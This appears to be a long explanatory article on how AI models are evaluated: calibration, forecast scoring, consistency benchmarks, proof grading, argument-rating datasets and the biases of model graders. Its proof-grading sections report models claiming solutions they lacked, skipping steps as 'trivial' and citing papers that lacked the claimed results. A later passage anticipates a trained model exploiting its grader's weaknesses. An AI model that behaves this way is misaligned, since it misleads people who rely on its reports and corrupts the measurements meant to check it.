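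Calibration is also a poor measure of hallucination, as Kalai and colleagues point out. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard benchmark covering many academic subjects, models state their confidence in each answer. When Kalai and colleagues reviewed it, most models had a calibration error of more than 70 points. A model could reduce that error to zero by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time, but its answers would be useless to anyone who ignored the stated confidence.

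Forecasts resist contamination because nobody knows the answers when the model makes its predictions, but scoring them reliably can take many questions. If events that a model calls 80% likely happen 70% of the time, its Brier score is on average only 0.01 worse than that of a model that states 70%. On any one question, though, the overconfident model scores 0.05 better if the event happens and 0.15 worse if it doesn't. It takes about 320 questions for the expected gap to be as large as its 95% margin of error. If the model instead claims to be certain of these events, about 36 questions are enough. These figures assume that the questions are independent, and 50 questions about a single election provide as much information as far fewer than 50 independent ones.

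Forecasts also take time to resolve. The Australian clinic waited about 14 months to ask its patients about regret, more than twice as long as leading models took to master ARC-AGI-3, so a benchmark built on such outcomes would mostly grade models that people had stopped using. Evaluators can save time by asking about events that happened after a model's training ended. They then have to make sure that the model can't look up the outcome online and that its training data stopped when its developer thought it did.

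A forecast for each option would help the daughter decide about her father's operation, but at most one of the two will be tested. If he has the operation, nobody will learn how he would have done without it. An evaluator can instead test both forecasts on large groups of similar patients, provided that the doctors haven't sent the fitter ones to surgery.

### Probabilities that have to fit together

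Many contested questions never resolve. For example, nobody expects an event that will settle whether an exact computer simulation of a human brain would be conscious. An evaluator can still test whether a model's probabilities on such a question are consistent with each other.

Cooper and colleagues built a benchmark for this called ACCoRD, part of their Conceptual Reasoning Index. It prompts one copy of a model for the probability of a claim A, and another copy for the probability that A and another claim B are both true. Since A is true whenever A and B are both true, P(A) must be at least as large as P(A and B). If a model gives a 40% chance that the simulation would be conscious, and in a separate conversation gives a 50% chance that it would be conscious and able to suffer, at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

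The Brier score shows that such a model is losing points for nothing. Suppose it had stated 45% for both claims. Adding up the penalties for the two forecasts gives:

| If the simulation is | Penalty for 40% and 50% | Penalty for 45% and 45% |
|---|---|---|
| conscious and able to suffer | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| conscious but unable to suffer | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| not conscious | 0.410 | 0.405 |

The consistent pair does better in every row, so it is an improvement whichever row is true. This is a rare case in which an evaluator can find a definite fault in a model's opinion on a contested question without taking a side.

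ACCoRD contains nearly 14,000 such constraints, of 18 types. Some concern preferences instead of probabilities. Language models wrote the constraints and an automatic process checked them. Cooper and colleagues then checked 567 by hand, and only those count towards the index. In August 2026 even the best models were well short of perfect consistency, and the researchers were very unsure when models would reach it. By contrast, *LogiConBench* (2026) reports that leading models already exceeded 95% on earlier tests of logical consistency. The tests differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that keeping opinions on disputed subjects consistent is harder for a model than avoiding contradictions in a logic exercise.

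*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) tests something similar without probabilities. It measures how often a model's judgments agree with its own earlier use of a concept. For example, an evaluator might ask a model to describe a patient who is too frail for surgery, then later show it the description and ask whether the patient is too frail. If the answer is no, the model isn't applying "too frail" consistently.

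But opinions can be consistent and still be wrong. A model might give the father a 98% chance of surviving the operation and a 95% chance of surviving it and still living independently a year later. These numbers satisfy the constraint, but they are dangerously optimistic if 90% of similar patients survive and only 60% are still independent after a year. One model might give a 5% chance that the simulated brain would be conscious and another 95%, and both could pass every test of consistency.

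A model can even pass some of the tests by answering 50% to everything, because P(A) is then never below P(A and B), and the probabilities of A and not-A always add up to 100%. It would fail a constraint covering three options, exactly one of which must be true, because its answers would add up to 150%. This is a good reason to use many types of constraint. Cooper and colleagues put most weight on failure, which they treat as a sign that we can't, by default, trust a model's reasoning on those questions. A pass is much weaker evidence, especially if a developer has trained the model on such constraints.

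### Doubt in ordinary prose

So far the model has had to express doubt in a form a program can read, such as an abstention or a percentage. But the daughter will get several paragraphs of advice, and the doubt will be in the wording. Kalai and colleagues recognise that people also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out details and asking questions. "Sometime in autumn" is an honest answer from someone who isn't sure of a birthday, but most benchmarks would mark it wrong. A percentage isn't always the solution, since readers don't want to be told that a model is "1/365 certain" of a date.

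Many hedges give the reader no information. "Every operation carries risks, and outcomes vary from patient to patient" applies to every surgical patient. A rubric that awards points for acknowledging uncertainty will reward this sentence, so a model that adds it to every answer will always earn those points.

On questions with known answers, an evaluator can measure whether a hedge carries information. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and adds "I may be wrong" to 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. An answer with the phrase still has an 80% chance of being right, so the phrase gives readers no information about whether the answer is right. Suppose a second model, also right 80% of the time, hedges on only 20% of its right answers and on 80% of its wrong ones. Its hedged answers are right half the time, and its unhedged answers are right 94% of the time. A grader that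 reads one answer at a time can't tell the two models apart, because the difference shows only across many answers.

Even an informative caveat does little good if readers miss it. An answer might recommend surgery in its first line and mention 800 words later that the supporting studies excluded patients over 75. That answer would pass a check for whether it mentions the limitation. An evaluator could require the warning to appear next to the recommendation, though that rule is easy to satisfy mechanically. A more direct test would be to have people read the answer and then ask them what could make the advice wrong, but that brings back the cost of human readers.

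The wording of a model's answer can also convey a different level of confidence from the number the model gives when asked how confident it is. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one that left out something essential, so that the right response was to ask for clarification. They gave these to three small open-weight models and had GPT-5 grade the responses.

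The models hardly ever asked for clarification. They picked an interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. The researchers also tried many ways of measuring the models' uncertainty, including asking each model to state its confidence as a number. In the tests that included unclear questions, this number was the best predictor of wrong responses for one model and the second best for another. So the stated number gave some indication of possible errors that the answers themselves did not. All three models are far weaker than today's best, which may be better at asking.

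The study also shows the limits of a single confidence score. A confidence of 60% in the advice to operate could mean that the model lacks a fact it could look up, that the daughter hasn't said what her father wants, or that doctors with all the facts would still disagree. Each calls for a different response. Goloburda and colleagues found that no one measure of uncertainty worked best for all kinds of question. Measures that treat disagreement between repeated answers as a sign of doubt did worse when a question had several acceptable answers, because a model can give different answers without being confused.

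In a long answer, a reader also needs to know which part is doubtful. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether models' confidence scores can identify that part. It uses SALT, a set of six artificial tasks that each have exactly one correct long answer, so a program can check every piece of a response without a grader. Across more than 50 models, confidence scores were fairly good at showing which lines were more likely to contain errors, but they largely failed to pick out the wrong item within a line. Step-by-step reasoning made the answers more accurate but made the confidence scores worse at ranking the pieces. If the same holds for medical advice, which the study didn't test, a model might correctly flag its paragraph on recovery as doubtful but be unable to show which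 percentage in it is wrong.

Omissions are harder to detect than bad hedges, because the grader has to notice something that isn't there. They are easiest to test when the evaluator knows what went wrong. For example, an evaluator can delete a file that a task requires and then check whether the model's final report mentions that it was missing.

A grader can look for such omissions by comparing a model's report with the log of what it did. If the model searched for studies of surgery in confused 80-year-olds, found none and recommended the operation anyway, the log will contain the failed search, and the grader can check whether the model told the daughter. But if the model never considered the father's confusion, the log won't show the omission, and only a grader that already knows the confusion matters will notice it.

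## Whether sound reasoning can be scored when the conclusion is contested

A model can state its doubts honestly and still reason badly, and bad reasoning can reach a good conclusion. Suppose the chatbot tells the daughter that her father should decline surgery because operations on people over 80 never succeed. Declining may well be right for him, but the reason is false and would mislead her in the next such decision. To catch this, an evaluator has to score the reasoning separately from the conclusion. Mathematics is the easiest place to try, because mathematicians agree on what makes an argument valid and often know in advance whether the conclusion is true.

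### Correct answers with bad proofs

By early 2025, leading models did as well as top students in math competitions where only the final number counts. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. Experts with olympiad experience marked each proof out of 7. Seven models earned less than 5% of the marks, and the best earned 30%. The models nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. One model, o3-mini, often skipped the crucial step by calling it trivial.

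In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often a correct answer came with a valid proof. Thirteen experts marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. On problems with a final answer, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about equally accurate when judged by the answer alone. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers contained a correct proof.

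The experts made mistakes too. Two of them marked about a tenth of the proofs independently, and they agreed on 90.4%. If each expert is wrong with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904

This gives *p* ≈ 5%. The true error rate is probably higher, because most disagreements arose when one expert overlooked an error, and both experts will sometimes miss an error that is easy to overlook.

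### Proof grading in 2026

Early model graders were far too generous. Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini mark the olympiad proofs using a marking scheme and a correct solution. It gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts had given them 0.9. Later in 2025, GPT-5's judgments matched those of the *Open Proof Corpus* experts on 89.3% of proofs, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other.

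Grading against a correct solution no longer has to be expensive. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had several models pass or fail 200 olympiad proofs that people had already marked. GPT-oss-120b agreed with the human decision 87.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 85.5%, at a hundred times the cost. Both figures are less impressive given that a grader that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time. Grayzel also tried a strict rule on 1,000 proofs, passing a proof only if three cheap models all approved it. Human markers had failed about one in seven of the proofs that passed.

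Awarding partial credit is harder. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct olympiad solutions and had two experts and a range of models mark the 48 results out of 7. They measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 7-mark gap counts 49 times as much as a 1-mark gap. The two experts' agreement was 0.76. Models that had a correct solution and the marking scheme stayed below 0.70 with ordinary prompting, and models that had neither reached 0.53 at most.

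The drop without a reference solution matters for contested questions, which have no such solution, and at the frontier of mathematics. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, June 2026), 30 mathematicians refereed 39 AI-written solutions to ten unpublished research problems, much as they would for a journal. Seven of the problems received at least one acceptable solution. The referees repeatedly noticed that the AI systems wrote out the routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A grader that gives credit for each well-written step would overrate such a proof.

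Model graders catch many research-level errors, but they are weakest where a mathematician would most want help. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an ordinary model grader caught eight of ten invalid proofs. The two it missed contained a false claim about unfamiliar mathematics within a rigorous-looking argument. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that graders of university-level proofs rarely give zero to coherent mathematics, even if it is irrelevant to the problem. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026), a stricter AI-assisted procedure accepted fewer wrong proofs but rejected more correct ones, so its overall agreement with the human verdicts did not improve.

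If someone can translate a proof into a language such as Lean, a program can check it, which avoids the problem. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) avoid it another way in *Beyond Benchmarks*, by asking models to try to prove statements that recent papers have refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader only has to recognise what the model is claiming. In the August 2026 edition, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof, a large improvement on 2025, when models claimed to have proved such statements. GPT-6 Astra called the statement false in 77 responses and said that it could not prove it in the other 91.

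That method requires a settled answer, and nobody has settled whether free will exists. Even in mathematics, validity is only part of what makes an argument good. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which tries to grade proofs on qualities beyond correctness, acknowledges there is no objective and easily quantified notion of proof quality.

### Rating the argument and leaving the conclusion open

Cooper and colleagues propose that evaluators rate arguments instead of conclusions on contested questions. Philosophers have never settled whether we should do whatever produces the most good overall, as utilitarianism claims. But supporters and opponents of utilitarianism often agree on which objections to it are important, and textbooks teach those objections.

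The strength of an objection depends on the position it criticises. For example, the objection that utilitarianism breaks down when infinite amounts of good are at stake is fair against someone who defends the theory without restrictions, but almost irrelevant against someone who defends it only for finite cases. A rater therefore has to see the objection alongside the text it criticises.

The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset pairs positions, which are short texts defending a view, with critiques of them. A model rates each critique and scores well if its ratings resemble those given by people. The positions come from books, blogs, coursework and other sources, and cover ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The September 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 positions, and models had written about half of the critiques. By August 2026,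 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions.

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Dimension | What the rater assesses |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can pin down what it means |
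| Dead weight | How much of the text adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Strength times centrality gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose the chatbot argues for the father's operation, and a quarter of its case rests on a claim that he would recover within a month. A critique that completely refutes this claim has a strength of 1 and a centrality of 0.25, for a product of 0.25. A critique that attacks the whole case but weakens it by only a quarter has the same product. Raters often divide the credit between strength and centrality differently, so Cooper and colleagues compare only the product. The overall score starts from this product and adjusts for insight, errors and bad writing. A critique that contains a perfect refutation but is otherwise muddled and full of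 mistakes might get 0.5.

One item concerns the old puzzle of whether a claim about what someone ought to do can follow from purely factual premises. The position offers a supposed example: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. Therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like plain facts about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, and the conclusion follows from them.

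According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise only reports the aunt's belief, and anyone can accept that report while thinking she is wrong. According to another critique, the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, because saying that all her beliefs are true includes saying that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1.

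Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave the worthless critique 0.9. It reasoned that the premise "smuggles in normative content", which sounds like a philosopher's objection. Cooper and colleagues describe this as one of the model's largest mistakes, but a typical one in that the model reached a wrong verdict without much thought. Showing models a few examples first made them reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

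Both critiques begin with the same sentence and conclude that the argument fails, so a score based on conclusions could not separate them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *FindTheFlaws* that a judge should identify the actual flaw in a bad solution, because we can't expect a judge who rejects it for the wrong reason to do as well on the next one. They assembled long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the invented language Lojban, with expert annotations of specific errors, so that researchers can check whether a judge has found the actual flaw.

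### How the raters settle their differences

Rating a short LMCA item takes 5 to 15 minutes. Raters work without seeing one another's scores. If their scores differ greatly, they discuss the item, and a rater who overlooked a point can add a new rating. The original rating stays on record.

Cooper and colleagues tested this procedure on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was correct largely agreed on how strong the critique was. The proposal predicts this, but it is only one case.

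Three disagreements stayed large. One was over a critique of the position that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending mainly on how convincing the rater found the comparison. When an argument consists of an appeal to intuition, it is hard to rate it without taking a side.

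### Turning ratings into a score

The 2025 paper mainly scores models by how they rank critiques of the same position. For each pair, the loss is zero if the model puts the critiques in the same order as the expert, the difference between the expert's two ratings if it reverses them, and half that difference if it rates them equally. The loss for a position is the average over its pairs.

Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model rates them 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5. The model correctly picks the best one but reverses the order of the other two.

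| Pair, by expert rating | Difference | Model's order | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.5 | correct | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | correct | 0 |
| 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.3 | reversed | 0.3 |

The loss is 0.3/3 = 0.1. If the model had swapped the best two, the loss would have been 0.5/3, or about 0.17. The loss is therefore large when the model confuses an excellent critique with a poor one, and almost zero when it confuses two that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43. This is sensible because the expert might have reversed those two on another day.

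A simpler score would be the squared difference between the model's rating and the expert's, but this would reward models for avoiding extreme ratings. Suppose every expert rating is 0 or 1 and a model picks the right one 80% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but only 0.16 if it answers 0.17 or 0.83, even though it understands the arguments no better. In 2025, only a few leading models had a smaller squared error than a program that gave every critique the dataset's average rating.

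GPT-5 had the best ranking loss in September 2025, at 0.080. Random ratings scored 0.173, and a few small models did no better. Extra reasoning before answering made little difference. Claude Opus 4.1's loss improved from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's worsened from 0.098 to 0.112, but both changes were within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guessed that developers had trained this kind of reasoning on mathematics and code, and that it did not carry over to philosophy.

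That finding may no longer hold. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later post about the same dataset, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.065 when it answered immediately and 0.050 when it reasoned first. The test was small and averaged a different number of answers in each condition, so how much the reasoning contributed remains uncertain.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

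In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other benchmarks into a Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA counts for 60% of the index. The other 40% is split equally between ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's opinions are consistent, and DTBench's decision theory questions. On each part, random guessing scores 0.

LMCA's contribution no longer uses the ranking loss. According to Epoch AI, the score is now the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Uniform harshness doesn't lower a correlation, so a model that rated every critique 0.2 too low could still score 100. Unlike the ranking loss, the correlation depends on whether the model rates a strong critique of one position above a weak critique of another. It can also include positions that have only one critique, which the ranking loss had to leave out.

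The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, with a margin of error of 2.1. Even a perfect judge of arguments would not reach 100, because the human ratings contain some noise that nobody could predict. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the disagreements between raters that the highest realistic LMCA score is about 85. The ceiling for the index is then

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

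Scores on LMCA had risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers roughly estimated that the benchmark would start to saturate in about a year. Claude Fable 5 beat Anthropic's other models on many benchmarks at the time but scored below Opus 5 on LMCA, so general ability does not fully determine how well a model judges arguments.

The index measures how well models judge arguments that others have written, but a model that recognises a good objection may still fail to think of it. LMCA can also be used to test how well models write critiques. One model writes a new critique of a position, and another grades it after seeing the rubric and the existing critiques with their human ratings. Cooper and colleagues say that these grades are fairly accurate and hope to add this test to the index later.

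### Training a better grader

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* also describes an attempt to improve a grader with the experts' ratings. The researchers started from Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, and had it rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. They averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so 70% on 8 and 30% on 9 would give a rating of 8.3. In training, they rewarded the model for putting its probability on digits close to the expert's rating. If they had rewarded only the average, the model could have matched an expert's 4.5 by putting half its probability on 0 and half on 9.

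The untrained model badly overrated some poor critiques. In one set held back from training, the expert rated 58 model-written critiques and 42 human-written ones at 0.1 or less. The untrained model rated 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. After training, it rated none of them that high.

A grader could achieve that last result by never giving high ratings. The better evidence is that the trained model also ranked unseen critiques more accurately in all five of the researchers' data splits, closing about half the gap to Opus 4.8. It had learned from only a few hundred rated critiques.

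The gap between 29% and 10% suggests that the untrained grader favored fluent, confident model prose. But part of the gap may come from how the critiques were selected. Cooper and colleagues deliberately included some model-written critiques that earlier model graders had overrated or disagreed about, and these may be unusually likely to mislead a grader.

The researchers plan to train other models to write arguments that the grader rates highly. They expect problems, because a model that gets thousands of attempts at a high score may learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses instead of learning to reason. Before training, the grader overrated 29% of junk, which would be a serious weakness in that setting. After training, it overrated 0%, but none of that junk had been written to exploit the new grader.

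### Style, and whose judgment it is

Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could score well above chance on LMCA merely by recognising who wrote each critique, because critiques by models are mostly weak and the long ones the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. The human raters weren't shown the source either, but they could often guess it.

The trained grader provides some evidence against this explanation. The researchers had the critiques reworded, which should remove many traces of the original style, and the grader kept its advantage over the untrained model. On Mandarin translations, two of the five trained versions did worse than the untrained model. When the researchers trained one version for four times as long, its error on the Mandarin critiques fell from 0.084 to 0.055, almost as low as on the English ones. But a critique that wanders between vague points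 will still do so after rewording or translation, and a grader could learn to mark that down without following the argument.

A more basic worry is that one person, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the critiques, so a model could get a high score by learning her tastes. Other raters' scores suggest that her ratings also reflect a standard she shares with colleagues, and that GPT-5 only partly matched it. Caspar Oesterheld rated 209 of the same critiques, and his ratings differed from her first ones by 0.139 on a measure that averages the differences over several dimensions. GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Two other colleagues' ratings were also closer to hers than GPT-5's were.

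The standard may be shared only by a small group. The raters were mostly co-authors who work on similar problems, and their rubric contains decisions that other philosophers might reject. For instance, a critique of the view that the mind isn't physical gets no credit for strength if it only points out that most philosophers disagree, though many people would treat expert opinion as at least some evidence. Under the rubric, raters must also interpret an ambiguous position mainly in whichever plausible way makes the critique look worst.

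Raters' background knowledge can also bring contested conclusions back into the scoring. One position is that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the idea that an act is wrong only if it is worse for a particular person, and the selected child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this idea intuitive, but there are well-known arguments against it. The raters had to decide how far to mark the critique down for those arguments, and they did not always agree.

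Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have produced different results. In their experience, raters disagreed far more because they read a text differently than because they differed over the right conclusion, but people with similar training are likely to disagree less about conclusions. If philosophers from several traditions rated the same critiques and agreed about as well as this group did, that would answer most of the objection. Until then, a high LMCA score is good evidence that a model can follow an argument as these raters do, but weaker evidence that it reasons well by standards most philosophers would share.

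### Asking many people about a whole speech

An evaluator could avoid depending on one rater by asking many. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 debate speeches on topics such as whether to ban anonymous posts. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. Twenty-three models then rated the same speeches.

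Some models agreed with individual human raters at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. Strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave them lower scores. Qwen-2.5-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, an old and weak model, about 1.5 on average, almost two points less than people did. A correlation like the one LMCA now uses would not show much of this difference. It is unclear whether the models or the people were wrong, since the people may have scored nonsense too generously.

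Fifteen ratings average out individual quirks, but the raters judged whether a speech was a good opening for its side, which it can be if it is vivid and well organised, even if its main argument is unsound. Sternlicht and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write speeches, and the best model graders rated them above those of expert human debaters. That may show that GPT-4.1 debates well, or that the graders give higher scores to prose similar to their own. LMCA scores strength and correctness separately, so it at least allows researchers to ask which explanation is right.

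### Ruling on one alleged mistake

Other researchers make the grader's task smaller. A grader may be unable to check a fifty-page proof, but can usually check whether line 12 contains a particular mistake. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, built a mathematics benchmark on this difference. One model sets a question that it must also be able to answer, and another model answers it. The first model then looks for a specific error in the answer. A panel of models rules on each alleged error, and a person decides if the panel is split. An answer counts as good if nobody can establish a mistake in it within a fixed budget.

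The ranking of models broadly matched their ranking on established mathematics competitions, with a correlation of 0.85 for one competition. Replacing the human with a much weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, hardly changed the ranking. Marro and colleagues infer that human mathematicians will be able to judge models far beyond their own level. This is encouraging, but the human rules only when the panel disagrees, so the weak model replaced only the last step, and stronger models may have already decided most of the outcome.

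The method could extend to contested questions, since people who disagree about surgery for the father can still agree that a particular sentence misreports a study. But even a narrow claim can be hard to get right. Claude Opus 4 got "The first premise already contains an ought" wrong, even though the claim concerns a single premise. Philosophers may also disagree about whether something is an error at all, as with the comparison between the two people without legs. A flawed answer also passes if no model detects the flaw.

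### When the format lowers the score

MoReBench rewards a model for raising the considerations that experts listed for a dilemma. Another way to test reasoning without scoring opinions is to have a model reconstruct someone else's argument. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three major ethical theories. They gave models either the premises or the conclusion and asked for the other. A model grader then compared the answers with the stored versions. A model can pass without endorsing the argument, just as it can say what a decision theory recommends without accepting it.

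Twelve models had F1 scores between 0.39 and 0.51, calculated from precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

The instructions explain much of why these scores look poor. The researchers asked for all the conclusions that the premises supported, but the key contained only one. Models often listed three to six. If a model lists three and includes the right one, it has found everything in the key (a recall of 1), but only a third of its claims match (a precision of 1/3), so its F1 is 0.5. If it lists six, with the right one still among them, its F1 falls to 0.29. The grader also gave zero to some models that split a stored claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves.

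Kierans and colleagues then changed the format for five newer models. When they told Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find, its F1 on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. With the best format for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Choosing the format after seeing the results inflates these scores, because some formats will have scored best by chance. In a fairer test, they used a single improved format for every model, and the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

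Removing the source text barely lowered the scores and sometimes raised them, which suggests the models had already learned these well-known arguments in training. The benchmark may therefore measure memory as much as reasoning. The grader agreed only moderately with a human marker (kappa = 0.52), and no philosophers have taken the test, so nobody knows whether 0.58 is a bad score.

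## Whether agreement with human raters shows that a model grader works

The usual evidence for a model grader is that it agrees with people. Most evaluators report agreement as a percentage, which is easy to misread. Suppose a doctor and a model grader each mark 100 answers about the father's operation as good or bad, and they agree on 80. How impressive that is depends on how many answers each called good.

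Say each called 80 of the 100 good. If the grader had handed out its 80 "good" marks at random, both would have said "good" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the answers and "bad" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They would have agreed on 68% without the grader reading a word. Cohen's kappa shows how far the grader gets from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

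Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If the doctor and the grader had each called half the answers good, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. A grader that called every answer good would get a kappa of zero.

Kappa can also make a good grader look useless. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) report that the standard software for RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing graders, always put the better answer first. When the correct label never varies, chance agreement equals observed agreement, so even a grader that picks the better answer 95% of the time gets a kappa of zero. After the researchers shuffled the order, the graders' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

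### What 541,000 verdicts showed

Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders from nine providers, including leading models as of April 2026, and collected about 541,000 verdicts. On MT-Bench, where people had chosen between pairs of chatbot answers, the graders matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time. Their kappas, which correct for agreement expected by chance, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each grader's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than its raw agreement rate.

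Correcting for chance explains only part of the drop. The percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappas apparently include them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best grader on this benchmark, went from 84.9% agreement to a kappa of 0.511. If chance agreement is about a third, as the paper states, that kappa corresponds to 67% agreement with ties included. Roughly half the drop therefore comes from including ties and half from correcting for chance.

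People would not have a much higher kappa. In the original MT-Bench study, humans agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties included, which is a kappa of about 0.45. A moderate kappa may therefore be the most that any grader can achieve.

JudgeBench is a better test of whether a grader can recognise a mistake, because its labels reflect objective correctness. Kappas on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Someone who chose Llama for its agreement with people's preferences would have one of the worst graders for catching wrong answers. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' reasoning to keep the comparison fair, so some graders may do better in normal use.

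They also found that a grader can give almost perfectly repeatable results and still be badly biased. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable grader, scoring 0.992 out of 1. But when it saw each pair in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased grader would have split its choices evenly. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder version of the same problem. These were the only two graders that combined very high repeatability with a strong position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a point of an even split.

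A grader that favours neither position overall can still be unstable. Minimax M2.7 favoured neither position by more than two points, yet it changed its verdict on 18% of pairs when the order of the answers changed. Its switches towards the first answer and towards the second nearly cancelled out. Some of them were probably random, since it was also one of the less repeatable graders.

### Position, length and formatting

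Position bias comes partly from how language models process text. Each word can draw only on the words before it, which gives early text more influence, and models also tend to use the beginning and end of a long prompt better than the middle. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites research on both effects and measures position bias in four graders, which compared pairs of summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. GPT-oss-120b picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary, on 24% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so on 53%.

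In Norman and colleagues' tests, GPT-oss-120b changed its verdict on only 5% of MT-Bench pairs and 12% of JudgeBench pairs. Banning ties probably explains part of the difference, since a grader that finds two summaries equally good still has to choose one.

The position that models favour also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) examined 908 summary comparisons in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The model chose the second summary in 794 of them and the first in one. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between an original research design and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6, which was almost unbiased on MT-Bench, showed one of the clearest position effects. When it chose correctly in only one of the two orders, its explanation for that choice identified the flaw 92% of the time, so it was usually able to find the flaw, but whether it did depended on the order.

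The standard remedy for position bias is to grade every pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of gradings. It prevents answer order from determining the winner, but if a grader's verdicts conflict on half the pairs, it provides no useful verdict on those pairs.

Longer answers are often better because they cover more, so a grader that treats length as a sign of quality will often be right. Early graders were notorious for relying on length, but Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this in the 21 graders they studied. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all of them.

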